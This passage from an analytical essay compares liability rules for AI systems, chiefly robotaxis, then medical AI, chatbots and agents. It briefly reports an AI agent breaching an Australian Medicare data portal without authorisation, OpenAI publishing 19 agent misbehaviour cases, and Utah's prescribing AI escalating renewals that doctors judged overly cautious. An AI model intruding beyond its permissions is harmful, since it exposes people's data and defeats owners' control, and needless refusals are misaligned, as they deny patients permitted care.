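Crash counts vary by chance, so a fleet that averages 390 crashes a year would still have more than 400 in about 30 per cent of years, and its expected bill under the fixed threshold is about $12 million a year. If the maker cut the average to 360, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent and the expected bill to less than $1 million. The maker therefore has reason to aim somewhat below 400, but almost nothing to gain from going below 350.

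A maker can also pass by changing where its cars drive. Suppose the fleet with 410 crashes adds 5 million miles on quiet freeways and has 5 more crashes there. It now has 415 crashes over 105 million miles, or 3.95 per million, which passes a threshold of 4 per million. The maker saves $41 million even though its cars have caused five more crashes. If officials match the baseline to the roads, and human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on those freeways, the limit becomes 405 crashes and the fleet still fails.

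Developers also have reasons besides liability to make their cars safer. Passengers avoid cars they think are dangerous, and regulators can suspend a service, as California did with Waymo's freeway trips. But these pressures exist under every liability standard, and they depend on outsiders noticing the problem.

### Shavell's objection to strict liability

Strict liability looks best in the table because what the maker pays always equals the harm. However, Shavell (2019) concludes in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that strict liability would not reduce crashes between two driverless cars.

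Suppose two such cars collide and their owners, A and B, each lose $25,000, for a total of $50,000. With no liability, each owner bears his own loss. Under strict liability, A's manufacturer pays B $25,000 and B's manufacturer pays A the same. Each manufacturer recovers its expected payments from its own customers by charging them for every mile they travel. A no longer bears his own loss but pays for B's through this charge, so a crash still costs him $25,000, half the total.

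Shavell gives the example of a safety feature that costs A $1,000 and prevents an average of 0.025 crashes. It saves society 0.025 × $50,000, or $1,250, so it is worth buying. But A saves only $625 and will not buy it, whether or not manufacturers are liable. Similarly, if an extra 1,000 miles of travel causes an average of 0.015 crashes, it costs society $750 but A only $375, so A travels too much.

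Shavell's solution is for manufacturers to pay the damages to the state. A then bears his own $25,000 loss and the charge for B's, while B bears her own loss and the charge for A's. Each faces the full $50,000 when choosing a car or deciding whether to take a trip. Injured people would rely on their own insurance, which Shavell considers a cheaper way to compensate them than lawsuits.

He also tests a fault rule, under which a manufacturer pays the other car's owner only if its own car is less safe than it should be. Manufacturers respond by making their cars safe enough. No one then owes damages for the crashes that remain, so people travel too much. If a manufacturer of substandard cars owes damages only to its own customers, the rule changes nothing, because customers pay in advance for the damages they later receive.

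The model assumes that buyers know how safe each car is. If they don't, strict liability does more good than Shavell allows, because it turns a hidden danger into a higher price. The model also covers only crashes between two cars. When a car hits a cyclist, only one manufacturer is involved and the cyclist suffers nearly all the harm, so ordinary strict liability makes that manufacturer pay nearly the full cost. Shavell accepts that strict liability may work tolerably well where injurers and victims are different groups, provided that careless victims cannot recover damages. Many injuries caused by robots are of this kind, including most of those that worry pedestrians.

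One of his arguments for strict liability over fault applies to any kind of accident. A court can only ask about precautions it has thought of, and it is unlikely to know whether a car should be able to detect black ice or how thoroughly a company should test a new material. A maker that pays for every crash has a reason to consider these questions itself. A rate test gives the maker the same incentive until it reaches the threshold, because any method of avoiding crashes counts. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation* similarly advises that broad performance measures let a utility choose how to improve, while narrow ones restrict it. The failure-pattern test is narrow, which is a drawback if the court picks the wrong pattern.

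### Research spending and careless operators

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule for robots that people operate or supervise, such as a surgical robot or a car with driver assistance. A careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both took care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. They call this manufacturer residual liability.

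Their model treats research as a lasting precaution, because a company that has developed safer software does not forget it. Expected harm is

(w × z ÷ r) × p × L

where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does whatever exposes them to it, p reflects the chance of an accident given how careful both are, L is the loss, and r is the manufacturer's research spending. Doubling the research halves the expected harm. If the manufacturer pays for that harm, its total cost is lowest when

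r = √(w × z × p × L)

Suppose yearly harm is 400 ÷ r, where r is research spending and both are in millions of dollars. If the manufacturer must pay for all the harm, its best choice is to spend $20 million on research, which leaves $20 million of harm, or 200 crashes at $100,000 each. Now suppose it is liable only if there are more than 400 crashes. It spends $10 million, which brings crashes down to 400, and stops there because more research would cost money without reducing its liability. Research and harm then total $50 million instead of $40 million. The result is the same whether exceeding the threshold makes the manufacturer liable for every crash or only for those above 400.

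The formula also implies that a popular robot deserves more research. If people use it four times as much, the best research budget doubles.

A careful operator is not liable under this rule, so they may use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to solve this by recording use and charging for it, much like Shavell's charge per mile. They also expect manufacturers to update old robots, or to lease robots instead of selling them so that they can replace dangerous ones. A manufacturer that has gone out of business will not update or replace its robots, so Guerra and colleagues would supplement the rule with inspections.

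They prefer paying victims to paying the state, partly because a victim who would receive nothing has little reason to sue. But their model excludes robots that need no operator. For a robotaxi, the closest equivalent is strict liability with a defence if the victim was careless.

### Targets that respond to performance

A moving baseline restores some of the incentive to improve that makers lose under a fixed threshold. If the threshold falls from 400 crashes to 320 next year, a maker with 390 crashes must improve or pay $39 million. How soon it improves depends partly on whose crashes determine the new threshold.

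If the maker's own record sets the threshold, the maker has a reason to hold back improvements. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a common example is the Soviet factory manager who avoided beating this year's production target because next year's would then be higher. Suppose a maker could introduce a software change now and cut its crashes this year from 390 to 300. Next year it will expand onto harder streets, which will add 50 crashes. If it makes the change now, next year's threshold is 300 and it owes $35 million for its 350 crashes, or $5 million under excess-harm liability. If it waits until next year, the threshold is 390 and it owes nothing, but 90 more people are injured this year.

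Setting the threshold for several years at a time would postpone the penalty for doing well. But governments find it hard to promise that they won't revise a target. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, a paper on regulated industries, reports that even Britain's unusually long regulatory contracts typically lasted no more than five to seven years.

The other solution is to use other companies' records. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed this for regulated monopolies, such as local utilities. The price a company may charge depends on the costs of identical companies elsewhere, so the company keeps whatever it saves by cutting its own costs. As a result, each company cuts costs by the socially efficient amount. The method also works for companies that differ, as long as the regulator can observe the differences. Shleifer's example is Medicare, the US health insurance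 programme for older people, which uses a similar method to pay hospitals by diagnosis.

A version for crashes would charge each fleet

$100,000 × (its own crashes − the average of the other fleets over the same distance)

If rivals average 400 crashes, a maker with 410 pays $1 million, one with 390 receives $1 million, and one with 100 receives $30 million. Every avoided crash is worth $100,000 to the maker, as under strict liability. Victims could still receive full compensation if each maker paid for its own crashes and then collected a refund based on its rivals' average.

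Diamantis's mixed baseline has no such refund, so a maker that beats it by one crash does as well as one that beats it by 300. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, explains that in theory any credible and achievable target should motivate a regulated company, because the company keeps a share of what it saves beyond the target. That reasoning doesn't carry over to injuries, because the benefit of beating the target goes to people who would otherwise have been hurt.

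The refund would lead people to travel too much. It gives back to makers, for each mile driven, roughly what an average fleet's driving costs other people, so fares would no longer reflect that cost. Yardsticks of every kind also work badly if the companies agree, even tacitly, not to improve, which is a realistic concern in a city with only two or three large fleets.

The best-rival test gives the leaders an even stronger reason to compete. In the earlier comparison, Fleet A had 100 crashes and Fleet B had 110. At $100,000 a crash, B owes $11 million and would spend up to that amount to overtake A. If B succeeded, A would owe $10 million, so A would spend heavily to stay ahead. Both could spend far more on safety than the avoided crashes would have cost.

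### Would strict liability keep safer cars off the road?

Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' concern about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to deploying driverless cars faster, and conclude that it is justified. The economic argument is much like Abbott's. Manufacturers would pay for all the harm their cars cause, while the human drivers those cars replace pay for only part of the harm they cause.

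The size of this effect depends on how safe the fleet is. In the running example, carelessness causes 300 of the 400 human crashes. At $100,000 per crash, human drivers owe 30 cents a mile if they pay in full for the crashes they carelessly cause. Under strict liability, a fleet with 350 crashes would owe 35 cents a mile, which puts it at a disadvantage even though it prevents 50 crashes. If injured people recover only half of what careless drivers owe them, human drivers pay 15 cents a mile, and any fleet with more than 150 crashes is at a disadvantage. A fleet with 100 crashes pays 10 cents a mile, less than human drivers pay in either case. Strict liability is therefore most likely to delay systems that are moderately safer than people.

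Such a delay could lead to more deaths. The RAND Corporation's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) considers what would happen if the United States allowed wide use of driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. It estimates that early introduction could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The researchers compared hundreds of possible futures because nobody knew how quickly the cars would improve or how many people would use them. They reasoned, in part, that developers could improve the cars faster once many were in use.

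That improvement matters more than the early start. Suppose human drivers have 400 crashes a year. A fleet that is 10 per cent safer, with 360, could replace them today, or a fleet with 100 could replace them in five years.

| Policy | Crashes over 15 years |
|---|---|
| Wait five years, then release at 100 crashes a year | 3,000 |
| Release now, then improve by 20 per cent a year until crashes reach 100 | About 2,230 |
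| Release now and never improve | 5,400 |

Releasing self-driving cars early is the best policy if the maker keeps improving them and the worst if it stops. A fixed liability threshold at the human baseline would encourage early release, but liability would then give the maker no reason to keep improving the cars. A legislator who cites RAND in support of such a threshold should explain what else would give the maker a reason to do so.

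More basically, RAND was asking when to allow the cars, not who should pay for their crashes. A government could allow a fleet with 360 crashes and still make the company compensate everyone it injures. If that made the service unprofitable, the government could pay the company for the crashes it prevents, instead of leaving injured people to bear the cost. Waymo has driven more than 270 million miles without a general safe harbour from American tort law, but mostly under negligence and products liability, so its experience does not show what full strict liability would have done.

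Ramakrishnan makes a related case for negligence over strict liability for general-purpose AI models. Many of their benefits go to people who never pay the developer. Strict liability would charge the developer for all the harm without crediting those benefits, which could discourage useful releases. This argument seems stronger for a model that speeds up medical research than for a taxi, whose passengers pay for most of the benefit.

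### What makers record and reveal

Under a fixed threshold, a maker with 401 crashes saves $40.1 million by keeping one out of the count, compared with $100,000 under strict liability or excess-harm liability. The injured person is also more likely to come forward under strict liability, because they can claim money. Under Shavell's own scheme, both sides save money if they conceal a crash and pay the state nothing. He relies on the cars' electronic records and compulsory reporting to prevent this.

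Manufacturer residual liability should lead manufacturers to keep better records, because a manufacturer that can prove the operator was careless does not have to pay. But manufacturers have no similar reason to preserve evidence that the operator was careful, so a court that wants both kinds of evidence would have to require the whole recording.

Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on those companies to discover them. The problem is probably worst under negligence, where an internal report on a danger can help prove that the company knew about it and did too little. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so it at least has a reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and that government bodies or neutral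 experts should check how developers investigate risks before release.

Relative standards also discourage companies from helping each other. If Fleet A tells Fleet B about a fix that prevents 20 of B's 110 crashes, B's total drops to 90, and under the best-rival test A owes $10 million for its own 100 crashes. Under strict liability, sharing the fix would not increase what A owes.

The next table puts these predictions together with those for the act test, assuming that officials do not match the baseline to driving conditions.

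| Rule | Release | Safety spending | Amount of use | Choice of conditions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Later for moderately safer systems | Any fix that costs less than the harm | Fares reflect harm to bystanders | Avoids places where harm exceeds what riders will pay | Reason to hide crashes, none to hide fixes |
| Act test | Once human-like mistakes are rare | Only on crashes a person would have avoided | Too much, since other crashes are free | Avoids tasks people find easy | Strong reason not to document known errors |
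| Fixed threshold | As soon as the maker expects to pass | Too much just above the threshold, none well below | Too much once the fleet passes | Adds easy miles | Large reward for hiding one crash near the threshold |
| Excess-harm liability | Early, since a near miss costs little | Right amount above the threshold, none below | Too much | Adds easy miles | Small reward for hiding a crash |
| Moving baseline | Early, while human drivers still set the standard | Continues while rivals improve | Too much while the fleet passes | Adds easy miles | Reason to keep fixes from rivals |
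| Best-rival test | Early for a leader, late or never for others | Possibly too much among leaders | Too much for the leader | Seeks easier routes than the leader's | Strongest reason to keep fixes secret |

### Surgery report cards

Hospitals provide some evidence of how people respond to being judged by rates. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. A poor result could damage a surgeon's reputation.

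Early studies reported dramatic improvements in New York, but they looked only at patients who had bypass surgery. That surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can turn down risky patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead studied about 1.8 million older Americans admitted to hospital with heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. The paper compared changes in treatment and health in the two states with changes in the rest of the country.

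After the report cards, bypass surgery became more common among the healthier patients, those who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Their chance of having it within a year of the heart attack rose by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, from about 15 per cent. It hardly changed for sicker patients. Both groups waited longer for some treatments, and hospital spending rose by about 4 per cent.

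The healthier patients did slightly better and the sicker ones did worse. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points on a base of 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point on a base of 5.5 per cent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not clearly change in another. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as the earlier studies had, the death rate, which was the published measure, appeared to fall even though heart patients as a whole did no better.

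Surgeons reported the same behaviour. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions.

Dranove and colleagues suggest three reasons a surgeon might avoid sick patients. A surgeon can see warning signs that the state's risk adjustment misses. A weak surgeon looks nearly as good as a strong one on easy cases. And a surgeon with few patients may fear that a run of bad luck will ruin their reputation, even if the adjustment is right on average.

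The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. The study covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved later. The main pattern remained when the researchers compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, although the rise in spending was no longer statistically clear.

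### Hospital readmission penalties

The US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, announced in 2010, works more like a moving baseline with a fine. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than the national average. The program first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the penalties at about $500 million a year. Eight in ten of the hospitals covered were penalized in the 2018 fiscal year, according to Healthcare Dive. The share is this high partly because a hospital that does better than average on most conditions can still be penalized for doing worse on one.

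A hospital can reduce readmissions by treating patients better or by refusing to readmit people who need a bed. Researchers therefore checked whether deaths rose, and they disagree.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) tracked monthly readmission and death rates for about 9 million hospital stays from 2006 to 2014. Readmissions for heart failure had been flat, then fell by 0.085 percentage points a month after the programme was announced. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge were already rising by 0.004 points a month. They rose by 0.010 points a month after the announcement and by 0.006 once the penalties began, but chance could explain those changes in pace. The researchers found no evidence that the programme had increased deaths. However, deaths in hospital from heart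 attack and heart failure, which had been falling before the announcement, stopped falling after it and began to fall again only when the penalties started.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared several periods between 2005 and 2015. The study covered 8.3 million hospital stays, according to The Hospitalist's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program may be doing more harm than good*. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among heart failure and pneumonia patients, but not among heart attack patients. For heart failure, the rate rose by 0.49 percentage points after the programme's announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. The researchers thought the programme might have caused the increase.

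However, MDedge reports that the same study found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, compared with earlier trends. Both results can be right if more patients were dying at home or in a hospice and fewer in hospital, because deaths counted from discharge would then rise without a rise in deaths counted from admission.

Both studies compare the whole country before and after the programme, so their results could reflect anything else that changed at the same time. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that had more to lose from the penalties with those that had less. He estimates that hospitals' responses to the penalties explain two thirds of the fall in readmissions, and deaths from heart attack also fell. Better care accounted for about half of the effect. The other mechanism he studied was a change in which patients hospitals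 admitted.

This is probably the most informative of the three designs, but it did not end the argument. In *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, Ziedan and Kaestner (2021) reopened the question of whether the penalties had reduced readmissions in the first place.

*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) found no sign that black patients had fared worse than white patients under the programme. *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions* (Gupta, David and Kim, 2022) found that hospitals passed the incentive on to a home care company that looked after their patients. This gives some support to the assumption in both liability models that incentives are passed along a chain of contracts.

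### What probably carries over to AI developers

Selection, or avoiding the harder cases, is the finding most likely to apply to AI developers. A surgeon has to turn away patients one at a time, whereas a robotaxi company can suspend service in heavy rain or exclude a difficult district. The company also knows more than any regulator about which trips its software handles poorly, so matching the baseline to broad types of road will miss some of the selection, just as the states' adjustments did.

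Refusing a trip is usually less harmful than refusing an operation, and it may be the careful choice. But somebody will probably still make the trip, often by driving themselves. Regulators can use the method of Dranove and colleagues and count crashes among everyone who travels in the city, including people the fleet turned away. If the fleet's crash rate falls while the city's total does not, the company may only have left the dangerous trips to others.

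Like a surgeon, a new company has good reason to fear a few unlucky results. It could fail a threshold by chance in its first few million miles, and might respond by driving only on the easiest streets. Bad luck matters less for a large fleet with hundreds of crashes a year.

The readmission penalties give reason for caution about rates that a defendant can influence by relabelling events. A hospital has discretion over whether to readmit a patient, but it can't relabel a death. An AI company has similar discretion over how many errors it logs and how many crashes it attributes to a human who had just taken over. It has less control over which injuries appear in police or insurance records, so a rate test should rely on those injuries where it can.

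Gupta's estimate that about half of the effect came from better care should not be applied to software. Thousands of doctors and nurses have to change their habits before a hospital system improves, while a developer can sometimes correct an error in every car at once, so improvement may be easier for developers than it was for hospitals. But a developer can just as quickly lower a fleet's crash rate by restricting where it operates, so regulators who publish that rate should also publish how many trips the fleet refused and how many it handed to a person partway through.

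## Applying the test beyond driving: medicine, chatbots and general agents

Driving suits a rate test unusually well. Every car in a fleet does the same job, an injury is plainly a harm, the odometer records how far each car has driven, and people drive on the same streets. A rate test in any other field needs the same four things: a task the system repeats many times, a harm both sides would count the same way, a record of how often the system did the task, and people who also do it. The table shows whether five uses of AI meet these conditions.

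| Use of AI | Repeated task | Agreed harm | Exposure | People doing the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | Yes, for injuries | Miles | Yes |
| Reading mammograms | Yes | Mostly, but two kinds of error need weights | Scans | Yes |
| Renewing prescriptions | Yes | Partly, since harm may appear months later | Requests | Yes, in several different ways |
| Chatbot conversations with people in distress | Loosely | A death is, but its cause is usually in dispute | Conversations | No close match |
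| General-purpose agents | Rarely | No | Tasks, actions or hours | Sometimes |

### Reading mammograms

In British breast screening, two people usually read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's software on the mammograms of 115,973 women whom five British services had screened in 2015 and 2016. The study used 39 months of follow-up records to determine who had cancer. The software and the human readers judged the same images, so the comparison needs no adjustment for differences in case difficulty.

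The first human reader recalled 5.5 per cent of the women and found 7.54 cancers per 1,000. The software recalled 6.5 per cent and found 9.33. About 17 women per 1,000 had a cancer that came to light at that screening, at the next one or in between. We can work out the errors per 1,000 women from these figures.

| Errors per 1,000 women | First human reader | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 9.7 | 7.9 |
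| False alarms | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Total, counting all errors equally | 57 | 64 |
| Total, counting a missed cancer as ten false alarms | 145 | 135 |

The software does worse than the human reader if all errors count equally, but better if a missed cancer counts as much as ten false alarms. The two perform equally if a missed cancer counts as much as about 4.6 false alarms.

Liability law does not provide a sensible way to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. A woman whose cancer the software missed may have a large claim, while a woman who had an unnecessary biopsy usually has a small one, even though *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and needless invasive procedures among the harms of false alarms. A maker that pays only for missed cancers will lower the score above which its software recalls a woman.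 The software will then miss fewer cancers but recall more healthy women, without having become any better at telling the two groups apart. A legislature or medical body would therefore have to choose how much weight each error gets.

The software's break-even weight also depends on what it is compared with. After both human readings and any arbitration, the five services recalled only 4.0 per cent of the women and found 8.03 cancers per 1,000. The software does better than that whole process only if a missed cancer counts as more than about 18 false alarms. Kelly and colleagues suggest using the software in place of one reader, so the first-reader comparison is probably fairer.

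Even whether a cancer was "missed" is open to argument. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans of 46 cancers that had appeared between screenings. They judged that the original readers had plainly missed 8, that 19 had not been visible, and that the other 19 had shown only slight signs. A court that counted only the 8 would find less than a fifth as much harm as one that counted all 46.

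The best trial so far, MASAI in Sweden, tested radiologists and software working together. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary cancer screening or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, reports that screening caught 81 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 74 per cent in the other, with false-positive rates of 1.5 and 1.4 per cent. Cancers between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes that difference as not statistically significant. The same paper reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. These results should be useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but they are weaker evidence about the software's own error rate, because radiologists may have caught its mistakes.

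### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing AI with less human involvement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic, an American company, to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances. A doctor must approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctors review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month.

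Doctronic says its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time. Medical Economics (2026) reports that this figure helped persuade Utah officials to go ahead. It measures how often the AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 500 urgent-care visits, and includes no renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81 per cent of those visits. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because a mistake made by both counted as a success, and the AI may have been right when they differed. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses preferred the AI's performance in 36.1 per cent of them.

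A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. This is also true of doctors, and a rate test would require data on how often their prescription renewals harm patients.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second doctor then reviewed the disagreements, which raised the share approved by at least one doctor to 97 per cent. This procedure could only raise the figure, because no second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had agreed.

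The AI declined to renew in the other 28 per cent of requests, and doctors called 31 per cent of its escalations overly cautious. If that share holds for all the requests it declined, the AI's decision matched the first doctor's in about 85 per cent of all requests. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. But a clinician was still authorising every prescription, so this record reflects the AI and clinician together. Even 250 patients without serious harm would be consistent with a true rate of serious harm above 1 per cent.

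It is also unclear which human practice should be the baseline. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should need a patient's full medical record. Many human prescribers don't have it or barely look at it. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office thought requiring a full record would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services do not meet. But it also recognised that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the pilot deals with long-term illness, where old test results matter most. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring them to.

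Suppose careful family doctors make 2 harmful prescription renewals in 10,000, doctors working through a queue make 6, and the AI makes 4. The AI passes the test if it is compared with the doctors working through a queue, but fails if it is compared with the careful family doctors. For the 22 per cent of Utah adults who have no primary-care provider, the realistic alternative to the AI may be going without the drug.

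The pilot's liability terms do not depend on any of these rates. Utah agreed to forgo some licensing enforcement, and Doctronic must protect the state against claims, but an injured patient keeps every ordinary legal remedy. In its public terms of service, however, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May 2026 the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

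Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

She also warns that approval of one use can quickly lead to much wider use. In October 2026 Utah approved an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne under doctors' oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Choosing a first treatment is a different task from continuing an old one, so even an excellent record on renewals would be poor evidence of how well an AI chooses first treatments.

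### Chatbots and people in distress

Families have sued chatbot makers over several suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, and a federal court treated the chatbot as a product. The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a later claim, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

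To apply a rate test, a court would have to decide who or what the chatbot replaced. A friend might notice a change over several weeks and tell someone, but the law rarely makes friends liable for missing the signs. A therapist is trained and has a professional duty to respond. A search engine returns links, perhaps with a crisis line at the top, but does not carry on a sympathetic conversation for months. If the chatbot replaced nothing, the user would otherwise have received neither its encouragement nor its advice to seek help.

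The result could depend entirely on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose it gives a suicidal user a crisis number three times but continues a conversation that a therapist would have interrupted to get help. It has done better than a search engine and worse than a therapist. Users would also have turned to different alternatives, and nobody recorded which.

The comparator is clearer when the chatbot takes on a familiar job. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman to come off her anti-seizure medicine. The obvious comparator is a doctor, and a court could apply the act test by asking what a competent doctor would have advised. But a chatbot can act as tutor, friend and doctor in a single evening, so anyone calculating an accident rate would have to sort the messages by role.

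Company figures help measure exposure, meaning how often a chatbot faces a dangerous situation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show how many of those people later harmed themselves, or what they would have done without ChatGPT.

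Counting suicides among a chatbot's users would not show how many it caused. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide each year if it had no effect. That is 80,000 deaths. If the chatbot prevented 1,000 of them and caused 200 others, the total would be 79,200. Researchers could easily miss a change of 1 per cent, especially since lonely or distressed people may be more likely to use chatbots. Even if they detected it, 200 families would still have lost someone because of the chatbot.

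A narrower rate is more practical. A regulator could give chatbots and human counsellors the same set of conversations and have clinicians grade the replies without knowing who wrote them. This would provide a repeated task, an agreed definition of failure and a human baseline. The set should include long conversations, since a chatbot might handle a single alarming message well but respond badly after months of contact.

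Such a test would still leave out part of what the developer did. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one of a company's models. A week later she asks another of the company's models, which has no memory of that exchange, for information that could help her harm herself. The second model's answer might look reasonable on its own. He thinks the court should ask whether the company could and should have monitored for the danger across all its models.

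### Agents

An agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending email or using websites. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. To calculate a rate from these cases, we need to know how much the agents did.

Suppose the agents carried out 10 million tasks of 200 actions each. The 19 cases would then amount to 1.9 per million tasks, or about one per 105 million actions. If the next version takes on tasks of 2,000 actions and misbehaves equally often per task, its rate per action will be ten times lower, although a customer's task will be just as likely to go wrong. Hours are no better as a unit, because an agent may do in one hour what takes a person a week. The count of cases is also doubtful, since it includes only those that OpenAI noticed and published.

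An AI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. Information Age reported that nobody told the government until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach would count towards an accident rate based on unauthorised intrusions, but probably not one based on bodily injuries.

The choice of human baseline is just as uncertain. Office workers almost never break into government systems during an assignment, so a single breach by an agent looks damning by comparison. Professional security testers break into systems regularly, but with the owner's permission. A company can hardly defend its agent by showing that it breaks in without permission less often than criminal hackers do. The act test is easier to apply here, because a court can ask whether a person with the same instructions would have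 known to stay out.

### When professionals rely on the same model

Ramakrishnan's first objection to statistical baselines is that they become circular. He imagines a model that most competent doctors use to diagnose a certain illness. It gives one doctor a wrong diagnosis, and the injured patient sues the developer. If the court compares the model's error rate with the profession's, the model will look adequate, because most of the profession's diagnoses now come from it. The patient then has to prove that her own doctor was negligent, which may be difficult if he did what nearly all his colleagues do.

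The arithmetic is slightly kinder to the patient than he suggests. Suppose the model is wrong in 6 per cent of cases, doctors working without it are wrong in 4 per cent, and 95 per cent of diagnoses come from the model. The profession's error rate is

0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.9 per cent

The model still does worse than the profession as a whole, but the gap has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.1. A court could probably detect the larger gap with several hundred diagnoses, but it would need several hundred thousand to detect the smaller one. So Ramakrishnan is right in practice, even before every doctor uses the model.

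A court could compare the model only with doctors who do not use it, which restores the 2-point gap. This works while there are enough such doctors and they treat similar patients. The last doctors to work without the model may be specialists who see the hardest cases, or they may work in clinics that cannot afford it.

Another reply is to freeze the baseline, using cases that people judged before AI became common. For example, anyone with access to the British mammograms from 2015 and 2016 can run new software on them and compare its answers with the original readers'. But a baseline with 39 months of follow-up is more than three years old by the time it is complete, and patients and equipment change. In the same study, the software recalled 6.3 per cent of women scanned on an older type of machine and 10.9 per cent of those on its newer replacement.

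The problem became clearer when Kelly and colleagues tried the software at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its recall threshold using 2016 data. It recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. A maker relying on the 2016 data alone would have had no warning of this gap. After the researchers raised the threshold, the software's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

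Frozen cases are therefore most useful as a first check, as long as makers cannot train their software on them. Because the baseline needs to be current, hospitals have another reason to collect some independent readings from doctors.

### No natural comparison group

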